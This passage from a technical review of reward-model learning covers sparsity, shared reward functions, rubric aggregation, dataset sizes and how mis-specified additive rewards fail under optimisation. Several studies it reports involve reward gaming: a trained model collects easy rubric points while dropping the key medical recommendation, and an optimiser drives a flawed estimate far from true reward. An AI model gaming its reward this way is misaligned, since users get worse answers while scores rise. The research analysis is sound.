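| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

These figures use whichever penalty strength gave the highest average accuracy, which makes the penalised models look somewhat better than they are. A curve fitted through all the trials on rm-static gives a gain of 0.9 points for the two smaller models. Both results are weak evidence of sparsity, because training the whole model can rearrange its internal numbers to suit the penalty.

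Freezing the language model and training only the final layer is a better test, since the preference data then can't move the axes. With Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 numbers in its last internal state, the penalty raised accuracy by at least three points. Few of the weights were nonzero:

| Choices (n) | Penalty strength | Nonzero weights, rm-static | Nonzero weights, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.018 | 4.5% (about 92) | 4.2% (about 86) |
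| 3,200 | 0.009 | 7.5% (about 154) | 7.2% (about 147) |

The share rose with the sample size because Yao and colleagues set the penalty to 0.5/√n, as their theory recommends. With four times as many choices, random errors in the fit are half as large, so the penalty can be half as strong, and the fit keeps weights with smaller effects.

The number of selected weights grew by about two-thirds. If exactly 90 weights mattered, it should have levelled off once the data had revealed them. The growth seems to fit Yuan and Zhou's assumption better, in which every part may matter a little but the sizes fall off quickly. Under that assumption, halving the threshold multiplies the count by up to 2^q, which would put q at about 0.75. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two sample sizes and some of the selected weights may be noise.

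The accuracy gain doesn't prove sparsity either. With 800 choices and 2,048 weights, an unpenalised fit can usually reproduce every choice in the training data, so almost any penalty on the weights might help. A penalty on squared weights, which sets none of them to zero, could have worked as well. I read these experiments as support only for approximate sparsity in one set of learned features.

*SparseRM* (2025) comes closer to using features that people can name. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal state using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. The reward model uses the features that best separate preferred from rejected responses. On a test of truthfulness, four of the top ten features concerned whether statements are correct, including one for "untrue remarks". Others were less obviously relevant, such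 as one for joking and pranks. The reward model is therefore sparse and some of its features can be named, but truthfulness is a narrow preference that one would expect to depend mostly on whether statements are true.

### Do people share a few reward functions?

Personalised reward models usually assume low rank, meaning that each user's reward is a combination of a few shared reward functions, with separate weights for each user. *LoRe* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) both make this assumption.

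In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe each person as a blend of a few prototypes. For a simple version of their model, they prove that the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with the number of prototypes instead of the number of features. However, the prototypes, which everyone shares, must also be learned, and the theorem requires on the order of d² people, where d is the number of features. With 1,000 features, that would be a million people, ignoring constants.

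PAL's most striking result is on summaries of Reddit posts, with labels generated by a rule in which a majority always prefers the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. Two prototypes were therefore enough by construction. With two prototypes and ten comparisons from each new person, PAL predicted 92% of new people's choices, compared with 55% for the best earlier method.

On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real choices between generated images, PAL reached 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for an earlier model. PAL beat that model even with a single prototype. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions had made the annotators' choices uniform. PAL therefore shows that a learner can exploit low rank when it is present, but it does not show that real populations have several shared reward functions.

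Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for shared directions in 550,000 comparisons. For each comparison, they subtracted the model's internal representation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences varied most. One of their models had 2,048 such directions and another had 4,096, but the gains from using more of them levelled off at around 100, and most of the best ones were among the first 40.

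They then blended the first 100 directions to fit preferences for qualities such as humour or scientific rigour, using five examples of each. With the smaller model, this predicted 90% of test choices, compared with 71% for a single reward. But blending 100 random directions reached 85%, so most of the gain came from adapting to the five examples, not from the choice of directions.

The theoretical link between these directions and preferences is also doubtful. The derivation assumes that the differences between chosen and rejected responses average to zero. For small differences in reward,

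log σ(t) ≈ −log 2 + t/2 − t²/8,

and the t/2 term carries the preference. If t averages to zero, only the last term is left, and it favours the directions in which responses differ *least*. So the case for the method rests on its test results.

More importantly, the components describe how responses differ, not how people differ, so they aren't evidence of low rank in the sense used here. They fit better with the idea that options lie near a low-dimensional surface, which reduces the data needed even if people's values aren't simple.

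Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) test low rank most directly, in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation, and checked whether the deviations helped predict new choices. They used frozen internal representations from an existing reward model and two datasets that identify who made each choice, PRISM and Community Alignment.

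On Community Alignment, the fitted model predicted 67% of new choices, compared with 64% for the existing reward model. Removing all the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, which is within the noise. Restricting the test to people with at least 200 comparisons made no difference. For new users, using five choices to learn a personal deviation made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared part alone.

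A null result like this could mean that the method cannot detect personal preferences. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues added opposite preferences for two groups of users to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. On a synthetic population of 60 users, a user's own fitted reward beat another user's by 40 points.

Eldagla and colleagues also explain why earlier results looked better. In LoRe's released code, rejected responses appeared with the brackets and quotation marks of a programming list, while chosen responses were plain text, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. After the researchers fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

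Taken literally, their finding supports the lowest possible rank, a single reward function for everyone. I doubt that people are so alike. The internal numbers came from a reward model trained to give everyone the same score, and that training may have discarded the features people disagree on. Eldagla and colleagues also caution that personal preferences could be present but weaker or encoded differently.

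### Additive models with named features

To find out whether rewards have low order in features people can name, we need to fit those features directly. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) does this for online arguments. A language model proposes features, and a sparse weighted sum of their scores predicts which of two replies persuaded the original poster. It was about as accurate as the best alternatives, and a filtered set with about half as many features lost at most half a point of accuracy.

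This is the clearest evidence here for a reward that is additive and depends on only a few nameable features. But the features came from searching the same kind of data, so some may already combine several simpler facts, as the price-earnings ratio did for Slovic's brokers.

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) looks like an even more direct test. It compares models that use four yes-or-no features with models that also use the products of the six pairs of those features. Average accuracy was 59.7% without the products and 59.5% with them.

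But the best-performing model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A tree can split on one feature and then on another, so it can represent interactions between the four features without being given their products. With that model, the comparison can't show whether the reward is additive. The comparison is more informative for models that can only add features, but even there, accuracy is so low that a small interaction could easily be missed.

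In the other direction, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that sentiment and politeness each have almost no correlation with which response people choose (0.017 and −0.007), though adding such features to a language model's representation improves its predictions. The paper attributes this to interactions, but there are other explanations. A feature can have a curved effect. If people like moderate politeness and dislike both extremes, for example, the correlation can be near zero even in a purely additive model. A feature can also improve predictions by correcting for another feature it is correlated with. Without a comparison between additive and interacting models, the result doesn't favour either.

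### When a checklist is not a sum

Developers now often write the features down themselves in a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, such as "advises calling an ambulance". A language model scores a response on each criterion, and a formula combines the scores into a reward. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the default is to sum or average the scores, with weights that designers choose or that a method learns from preference data. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this explicit aggregation. In the alternative, implicit aggregation, the language model receives the whole rubric and produces one overall score.

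Rubrics make it possible to keep the features fixed and change only how they combine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does this for medical advice by training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on several versions of the reward. Another language model graded how well the answers covered the kind of criteria used in training, and how appropriate they were according to separate criteria written by physicians.

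| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, each of which counts only if all its criteria hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Weighted sum, answers limited to half the length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |

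When the reward is a weighted sum of criteria, a model can make up for missing the one important decision by earning easy points elsewhere. In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming an extra item without analysing it raised this reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the criteria removed the gain from naming items.

This is good evidence that the value of medical advice isn't additive in these criteria, but it doesn't show that interactions explain the whole problem. Grouping recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness. No criterion penalised burying an urgent referral under pages of other advice, so some of the loss came from a missing feature. The judge that gives one overall score may also do better partly because its score can reflect things the criteria omit.

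The effect of the additive reward also varied by subject. It reduced appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. Results from medical triage therefore can't be assumed to hold for everything people ask a language model to do.

A rule that requires several criteria to hold at once is formally a high-order interaction, because it multiplies all their verdicts together. Whether it behaves like one depends on how often the criteria hold. Suppose a group has six criteria, each of which holds independently with the same probability. The functional ANOVA decomposition then gives:

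| Chance that each criterion holds | Variance from single criteria | Including pairs | Including triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 70% | 34% | 71% | 92% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% | 65% |

If responses usually meet each criterion, a pairwise model is nearly right, because most failures involve only one or two criteria. But when each criterion is met at random half the time, even a model that includes three-way interactions leaves a third of the variance unexplained. A learner could therefore find that the same rule is low-order on good responses and high-order on poor ones.

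*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses more specific interactions, in which some criteria make sense only if another holds. For example, credit for using evidence should shrink if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the response gives medical advice. The method links each such pair of criteria. When the first criterion fails, the second keeps 60% of its credit if the link is weak, 20% if it is strong, and none if the first determines whether the second applies at all.

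Suppose the link is strong and the judge thinks the facts have a 30% chance of being right. Credit for evidence is then multiplied by 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. A single link makes two features interact. Chains of links, or several links to the same criterion, produce higher-order interactions.

They trained two language models with three versions of the reward. The figures are average scores over benchmarks for medicine, writing and law:

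| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Credit removed entirely if a linked criterion fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Credit reduced according to the link | 72.6 | 73.9 |

This finding fits low-order structure better than any other on language models. Accounting for a few dependencies between criteria improved the results by six or seven points, but all-or-nothing rules did worse than ignoring the dependencies. One likely reason is that judges make mistakes, and under an all-or-nothing rule one wrong verdict can remove credit that a response deserved. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found that partial credit within groups worked about as well as requiring every criterion to hold.

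Some developers nevertheless build in strict rules. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and a weighted sum otherwise. This resembles Microsoft AI's rule for unsafe responses. Such rules show that these designers don't trust a plain sum, but their design choice is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

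These rubric studies all compare rewards by the quality of the answers they produce, usually as judged by a language model. None measures how people's own choices depend on the criteria. The studies are evidence against order one in the criteria that developers typically write, but they don't show whether order two or three would be enough.

### Do values pass through a bottleneck?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that human values are learnable only because evolution compressed motivation into a few narrow channels. Small genetic changes could then alter one kind of behaviour without affecting the rest. On this view, the inconsistency of human values is a sign of compression, and it may make them easier to learn.

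The post supports this with a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning a reward by watching an expert act. In the letters used here, it is enough to observe

n = 2d · log(2d/δ) / (e · (1 − γ))²

demonstrations, where e is the tolerated loss, δ is the chance of failure, and γ determines how many steps ahead matter. With e = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Steps ahead that matter | d = 10 | d = 1,000 |
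|---|---|---|
| About 10 (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| About 100 (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

According to the post, we would be "doomed" if learning complex values took at least 20 billion samples, and a bottleneck could cut the number of samples needed by a factor of about 200.

I don't think the formula supports such a strong conclusion, because it gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, not a necessary one. Most of the 21 billion comes from the long horizon, which contributes a factor of 10,000. The requirement also grows only slightly faster than d, because the formula assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. At the earlier rate for weighted sums, learning a reward with 1,000 features to an error of 0.1 would take about 100,000 pairwise choices, ignoring constants. The data requirement becomes impractically large when many features interact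 in arbitrary ways, but the post's calculation doesn't cover that case.

The post also cites Luo and colleagues' finding that the most useful directions come early. A commenter on the post adds evidence from "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. One or a few internal directions often control this change, which suggests that the model represents good and bad in a space with very few dimensions.

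Another commenter objects that such a direction only points to what the model already knows. A language model may well have one direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The direction is useful only to a system that has already learned the concept, so we can infer little from its size about how much data it took to learn what goodness is.

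In reply, the first commenter agrees that the content lies in the weights that the direction activates, but argues that there can't be an enormous amount of it, because a model that fits in eight gigabytes contains a decent approximation of goodness along with everything else it stores. The commenter also expects fewer than ten components to explain most of the variation in how people rank actions, though nobody in the exchange has measured this.

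The objection seems right to me, but it matters less for reward models than it first appears, because a developer starts with a language model already trained on ordinary text. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues with 800 choices, the final layer had about 92 nonzero weights out of 2,048. Recording which ones they are takes roughly 540 bits, and storing each as a 16-bit number takes another 1,500. The underlying language model has about a billion parameters, or some 16 billion bits. Preference data had to determine only the roughly 2,000 bits in the final layer.

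So these findings support the idea that values have a short description *relative to a language model*, though a description from scratch could still be very long. They don't show that values have low order in features people can name, or that the short description is accurate. Even when Yao and colleagues trained all of Llama-3.2-1B, it predicted only about two-thirds of people's choices.

Another reply to the evolutionary part of the argument is that people learn their values from a lifetime of complicated experience. Even if the brain's built-in rewards are simple, the values they help people learn can be much more complicated.

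The post proposes testing whether predictions improve quickly up to about 150 comparisons and slowly after that, as they should if values have about ten dimensions. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the number of nonzero weights was still growing between 800 and 3,200 choices, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because one direction in a model's internal state can involve hundreds of weights. The result would also depend on the language model. If two models learned from the same people, improvement would slow after fewer comparisons for a model that already represents what people care about than for one that doesn't.

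## How far does the preference data that exists go?

Open collections of preference data now contain tens of millions of comparisons, but people judged only a small share of them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) believed SynPref-40M, released with *Skywork-Reward-V2*, was the largest curated collection at the time. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after filtering. Human annotators worked only on the first stage, which yielded about a million pairs, and language models also labelled some of those. Language models and reward models did the rest of the filtering.

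*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Each pair contains two answers to the same question, and the one with more net votes counts as preferred. The votes are human judgements, but the voters didn't compare the two answers side by side, and an older answer has had longer to collect votes.

Datasets in which people judge the options directly are much smaller. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses in its experiments, has 10,461 comparisons, each with two labels from experts and two from crowdworkers. *Reward Lightning* (2026) has 64,390 pairs of videos, but only five annotators rated them. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) contains 1,331 pairs of legal answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 821 usable judgements from 87 people about how an assistant should use what it remembers.

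Expert labels are expensive mainly because they take time. *OSReward* (2026) reports that judging whether software agents had completed their tasks took about 800 hours. Three graduate students judged each recording independently and wrote down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. Slovic's stockbrokers needed four to five minutes per company. At five minutes each and an assumed wage of $50 an hour, an expert label costs about $4.

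### Random error and real disagreement

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 51% of people choose answer A and 49% choose B. Everyone might be nearly indifferent and choose almost at random, or half the population might firmly prefer A and the other half B. Two random people would agree about half the time in both cases, so somebody has to ask the same people again to tell the cases apart.

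For a given comparison, let p_i be the probability that person i chooses A. Averaging over people gives

(agreement with oneself) − (agreement between people) = 2·Var(p_i).

If people repeat their own choices 68% of the time but agree with each other only 60% of the time, their probabilities of choosing A have a variance of 0.04, so a person's probability typically differs from the average by 20 percentage points.

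*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured the first of these rates. Ten people judged 75 comparisons again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one response much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and because people could also answer "about the same", the figure isn't strictly comparable with one from a forced choice. Still, it suggests that much apparent disagreement is random error.

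*LegalRewardBench* reports around 80% agreement between people, based on a check of 5% of its pairs. We can't subtract this figure from the 68%, because the tasks are different and legal answers have clearer standards.

Annotation procedures also affect agreement. The annotators for *Reward Lightning* rated pilot batches of 200 pairs and discussed their conflicting ratings, repeating this until agreement stabilised. This reduces careless errors, but it also removes real differences in taste. Liu and colleagues gave annotators specific guidelines for each pair and acknowledge that the resulting labels may miss minority preferences. High agreement in such datasets therefore doesn't show that the public agrees.

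### Supply and demand

The earlier example with 20 features and s = 2 required 6,300 numerical scores for an additive reward, 190,000 for pairs and 3.6 million for triples. The target error was a tenth of the rewards' standard deviation. To keep that relative target while changing the agreement rate a, we need about

(number of scores) / (Var(r)·(1 − a))

choices, where Var(r) is the variance of the rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale. Higher agreement lowers 1 − a but raises Var(r) by more. If rewards are normally distributed and everyone shares one reward function, agreement of 64%, 68% and 80% corresponds to variances of about 1, 1.65 and 6.4.

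| Order of interaction | Choices at 64% agreement | At 68% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,000 | 12,000 | 4,900 |
| 2 | 520,000 | 360,000 | 150,000 |
| 3 | 10 million | 6.8 million | 2.8 million |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates that leave out the theorems' unknown constants. The last column is probably too optimistic because it is hard to infer the size of a difference from lopsided choices. Still, going from order one to order three changes the requirement by a factor of nearly 600, compared with a factor of three or four for the agreement rate.

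The next table divides the data available by the data needed at 64% agreement:

| Data | Choices | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynPref-40M after filtering | 26 million | 1,500 | 50 | 2.6 |
| Stack Exchange votes | 15 million | 860 | 29 | 1.5 |
| SynPref-40M, stage with human annotators | 1 million | 57 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| MultiPref, counting every label | 42,000 | 2.4 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

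A million human choices would be roughly enough to learn one reward function with arbitrary smooth interactions between pairs of 20 features. At five minutes and $4 each, the 520,000 choices would take experts 43,000 hours and cost about $2 million, which is a lot for a university group but affordable for a large AI developer. The ten million choices needed for interactions among triples would cost about $40 million.

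The data doesn't go as far if the reward function changes completely from topic to topic. With 100 unrelated topics, a million choices leaves 10,000 per topic, which is less than the 17,000 needed for an additive function. The 26 million mostly AI-labelled comparisons would leave 260,000 per topic, half of what a function with pairwise interactions needs. But topics surely have a lot in common, and a model that learns the common parts from all topics together would need less data.

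Existing datasets have far too few labels per person to fit a separate function with pairwise interactions for each individual. MultiPref has an average of 184 labels per annotator, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has nine. A personalised reward model therefore has to learn most of its structure from other people's choices.

### Changing the assumptions

The number of features that matter to people is unknown, and so is the smoothness of their rewards. Here are the choices needed under other assumptions, again at 64% agreement:

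| Features (d) | Smoothness (s) | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | No structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8,700 | 120,000 | 1 million | 28 million |
| 20 | 2 | 17,000 | 520,000 | 10 million | 3 × 10^12 |
| 100 | 2 | 87,000 | 14 million | 1.4 billion | 3 × 10^52 |
| 20 | 1 | 55,000 | 5.2 million | 310 million | 3 × 10^22 |
| 20 | 4 | 9,800 | 170,000 | 1.8 million | 28 million |

Human data is enough to learn an additive reward in every row. The conclusion about pairs depends more on the assumptions. With 100 features, or with rewards that have kinks, learning interactions between pairs of features takes millions of choices, and only the collections of forum votes and AI labels are that large. In those cases, learning interactions among triples takes more data than any of these collections contains.

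Whether learning is hopeless without low-order structure also depends on the assumed number of features and smoothness of the reward. With ten features, or with 20 features and very smooth rewards, learning an unstructured reward takes about 28 million choices, close to the size of SynPref-40M. With 20 features and s = 2, it takes about 100,000 times as many.

Sparsity would help most in the row with 100 features. If only ten of the 4,950 pairs mattered, finding and fitting them would take tens of thousands of choices instead of 14 million.

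### The number of people matters too

All these figures treat choices as independent draws from one population, but thousands of choices by the same person share that person's tastes. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that takes this into account. Let J be the number of raters and n the total number of choices, divided equally among them. Let W be the average variance of the prediction loss within one rater's choices, and B the variance of the average loss between raters. For a fixed reward model and many raters, the gap between its average loss on the collected choices and on new choices by new people is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most about

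√(2·ln(2/δ)·(W/n + B/J)).

More choices from the same raters shrink W/n but leave B/J unchanged. For a given n, the bound is smallest when every choice comes from a newly drawn rater. A second version of the bound covers a reward model selected from a class by fitting the data. It replaces ln(2/δ) with a quantity that grows with the metric entropy, the logarithm of the number of clearly different candidates. Restricting the class to low-order functions therefore improves the guarantee for new people as well as for new options.

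The number of annotators limits how accurately an average reward function can be learned. Suppose each person's reward function differs from the population's average by 0.5, in root-mean-square terms. The average over J random people is then off by about 0.5/√J. With five people the error is 0.22, so they couldn't reach an error of 0.1 however many pairs they judged. With 25 people it is 0.1, and with MultiPref's 227 it is 0.03. A few hundred people are therefore enough to estimate the average if they resemble the population the model will serve, but paid annotators may not resemble it.

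To predict a particular person's choices, Barreto and colleagues learned shared features from 60,829 comparisons in UltraFeedback and then fitted only the weights for each new user. About 30 choices per user were enough for good predictions. But their main experiments used artificial users, who all judged responses by the same 13 measurable features, added up their likes and dislikes, and chose the response with the higher total without random errors, so real people would probably need to make more choices.

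### More values, or more combinations of values?

The number of values people hold could also increase the amount of data needed. Im and Li (2025) study this in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on choices without fitting a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how much training raises the probability of one response relative to another.

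In their model, each value has two clusters of examples, one that fits the value and one that goes against it. With V values and Q examples in each cluster, the share of new choices that the trained model gets wrong is, with high probability, at most

2·V·Q²·e^(−Q/45).

Guaranteeing an error rate of 5% requires a Q of about 880 for ten values, 990 for 100 values and 1,110 for 1,000 values. The number of examples per value therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of values. The total is about 18,000 examples for ten values and 2.2 million for 1,000.

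This number is sufficient but may be far above what training requires. An earlier version of the paper, Im and Li (2024), *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, had e^(−Q^(1/4)/6) in place of e^(−Q/45). For ten values, the earlier bound falls to 5% only at about nine billion examples per cluster. Anthropic's persona dataset, which Im and Li use as an example, has 500 statements that fit each personality trait and 500 that don't. At that size even the newer bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

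The values in this model also don't interact, which matters more for low-order structure. In the 2024 version, the clusters are tight, their directions are perpendicular, and every example in a cluster has the same correct answer. An example can be about honesty or about kindness, but not about a response that is honest and unkind. The logarithmic law doesn't cover such conflicts between values. If people resolve each conflict in its own way, the number to learn grows with the square of the number of values, from 45 pairs for ten values to 4,950 for 100.

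### What pretraining and AI labels add

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2025) represents what a reward model inherits from pretraining as a network whose nodes are possible responses. A human comparison links two responses. Pretraining adds links between responses by making their rewards correlated, for example because they have similar meanings. To estimate the difference between two responses that nobody compared, the reward model in effect follows a path of links, and each link adds uncertainty. Pretraining shortens the paths, so each comparison gives information about many more responses.

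The choice of which responses to compare also matters. Qiu and colleagues generate responses as a tree, so that many share the same opening and then diverge. In their theory, this reduces uncertainty by a factor of up to the order of log n / log log n, where n is the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, that is about five for a million comparisons. Language models trained with this method won an average of 65% of comparisons against baselines across three tasks.

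Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on votes from the whole of Stack Exchange and another on votes from its mathematics board alone. The first scored 62.8% on a test of general human preferences, and the second scored 62.9%. Since mathematics questions can't teach a model much about what people want from a poem or a recipe, a plausible explanation is that the votes mostly taught the models to use a general notion of a good answer that they already had.

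AI-generated labels are cheap, but they contain the labelling model's errors. Suppose the labelling model chooses according to r(x) + b(x), where r is people's reward and b is a systematic bias, such as one towards long answers. A reward model fitted to its labels approaches r + b, so its error can't fall below the root-mean-square size of b, however many labels there are.

We can then use human labels to correct the bias instead of to learn the whole reward. In the example with 20 features, suppose b has size 0.3 and involves only pairs of features. By the same formula, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 160,000 human choices, compared with 520,000 from scratch. If b is additive, about 9,500 are enough. So AI labels save the most human effort when their errors are simple, even if people's values are complex.

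Liu and colleagues provide evidence that human labels still matter. They added new pairs to a starting dataset and measured the average benchmark score of the resulting reward model. Filtering the new pairs with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with human annotators raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled improved the AI filtering by 0.9 points.

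The quality of the human work also made a large difference. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. Adding written guidelines for each pair increased the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and AI assistants as well increased it to 3.2. The language models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to use the strongest ones at scale, so newer models might need less human help.

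### How accuracy grows with data

More data helps only if the labels are good. Liu and colleagues trained on an additional 12 million unfiltered pairs from an early version of SynPref-40M and did no better than with the starting dataset. With filtered pairs, the scores kept rising as they added data. A reward model with eight billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs (1.8% of that version), beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion.

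They also took pairs that had been filtered out, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some of them, and added these to the training data. Their largest model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing labels should help only if most of them were wrong, so part of the public data seems to have been worse than random, but they did not check these pairs by hand.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs, and the results depended on what they tested:

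- On detecting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content, the loss fell as a power of the amount of data, for models of every size.
- On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding, the larger models improved in this way on more of the tests than the smaller ones.
- On subjective preferences, more data brought no clear improvement.

Minimax theory also predicts power laws, but the exponent depends only on the ratio m/s, so such a curve isn't enough to determine the order of human preferences. Random choices also add a constant to the loss that someone would first have to estimate and subtract. Pretraining complicates this further because the model isn't learning the function from scratch.

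Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on subjective tests to style. Their models became more neutral about style during training, while some of the tests reward longer or richer answers. In the terms above, the forum voters' reward differs from the test judges' reward by a bias b. More votes can't remove this bias, but a smaller amount of data from the right people can. Wang and colleagues trained the models further on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. Starting from the forum-trained model improved many results by more than 5%. The gains were larger with less human data and exceeded 10% on some tests.

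Random error also limits how high accuracy can go. If a person repeats a choice with probability a, no reward model can predict that person's choices more often than

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

of the time. For the 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, this is 80%. The main eight-billion-parameter model from Liu and colleagues predicts 77.3% of real users' choices on one benchmark, compared with 64.2% for two earlier models with 70 billion parameters. If those users are about as inconsistent as the ten people in the memory study, little of the remaining error comes from a shortage of data.

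## What happens if the assumed structure is wrong?

When an additive model misses an interaction, collecting more data reduces the variance but not the resulting bias. Allowing higher-order interactions reduces the bias but increases the variance, because the model has more parts to estimate.

Using comparisons instead of scores doesn't remove the bias. The subtraction that Lee and colleagues analyse cancels errors that depend only on the prompt, but not errors from missed interactions between prompt and response.

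### The best order rises with the amount of data

Suppose a reward has 20 yes-or-no features and a total variance of one. Single features account for 80% of it, pairs for 15% and triples for 5%. A modeller fits every part up to order m to n scores with unit noise. The squared error is then roughly

(variance of the omitted parts) + (number of fitted parts)/n.

| Scores (n) | Order 1 (21 parts) | Order 2 (211 parts) | Order 3 (1,351 parts) |
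|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.26 | Too few scores to fit |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With 1,000 scores, the additive model is the best choice even though it is wrong. Adding an order of interaction improves the model once the number of scores exceeds the number of added parts divided by the share of the variance they explain. This threshold is about 1,300 scores for pairs and 23,000 for triples. If pairs explained only 1% of the variance, the threshold for including them all would be 19,000 scores.

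In practice the modeller doesn't know these shares and has to choose the order by testing on held-out data, as Kandasamy and Yu do. In their experiments the held-out error had a single minimum, so it was safe to stop raising m once the error began to increase. They also prove a bound for rewards that aren't low-order. For any η > 0, the expected squared error is at most

(1 + η)·(approximation error) + (1 + 1/η)·(estimation error).

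The approximation error is the squared distance from the true reward to the closest function the method can fit, and it usually falls as m rises. The estimation error rises with m and falls with n. How quickly m should grow with n is an open problem, because it depends on how much of the reward lies in high-order interactions.

A method that allows every interaction can still miss the high-order ones. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2025) discusses this for ordinary kernel ridge regression. With d features and a sample size n somewhat larger than d^p, the method learns the parts of the target up to order p, and the higher-order parts remain as error. In the paper's example, there are 200 features with values of +1 or −1, and the target is x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2·x3. The triple product accounts for a quarter of the variance,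 and the error stays large even when n is on the order of d², or 40,000.

The poor fit still shows which three features matter, because each also has an effect of its own. Zhu and colleagues measure how strongly the fitted function changes with each feature, then refit with more weight on the influential ones. This recovers the interaction from far fewer examples, as long as the interacting features also have effects individually or in smaller groups.

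### When a system optimizes the estimate

Average error measures how accurate a reward model is on options like those in its training data. A system that optimizes the reward model searches for the options with the highest estimated reward, which may be unlike anything in the data.

Take the reward

r = x1 + x2 − 1.8·x1·x2.

The features could be doses of two drugs that each help a patient but interfere with each other. Suppose both doses in the data are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A small increase in x1 raises the reward at a rate of 1 − 1.8·x2, which averages 0.55 because x2 averages 0.25. The best additive fit is therefore

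r̂ = 0.1125 + 0.55·(x1 + x2).

The single-feature parts have a combined variance of 0.0126 and the interaction has a variance of 0.0014, so a fit that uses only the single-feature parts explains 90% of the variance. Its root-mean-square error is 0.0375.

Now let a system choose any doses up to some limit. Both slopes are positive, so it sets both doses to the limit.

| Highest dose allowed | Estimated reward of the choice | True reward of the choice | Best possible true reward |
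|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The additive model identifies the best option within the range of the data, but outside that range its estimate keeps rising while the true reward falls. Giving both drugs, (1, 1), has a true reward of 0.2, which is below the training data's average of 0.39. Giving one drug alone, (1, 0), has a true reward of 1.

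More data from the same range wouldn't change this choice. Data covering all doses up to 1 would lower both slopes of the best additive fit to 0.1, and the fit would explain only 7% of the variance, so the modeller would see that something was wrong, but the model would still pick (1, 1).

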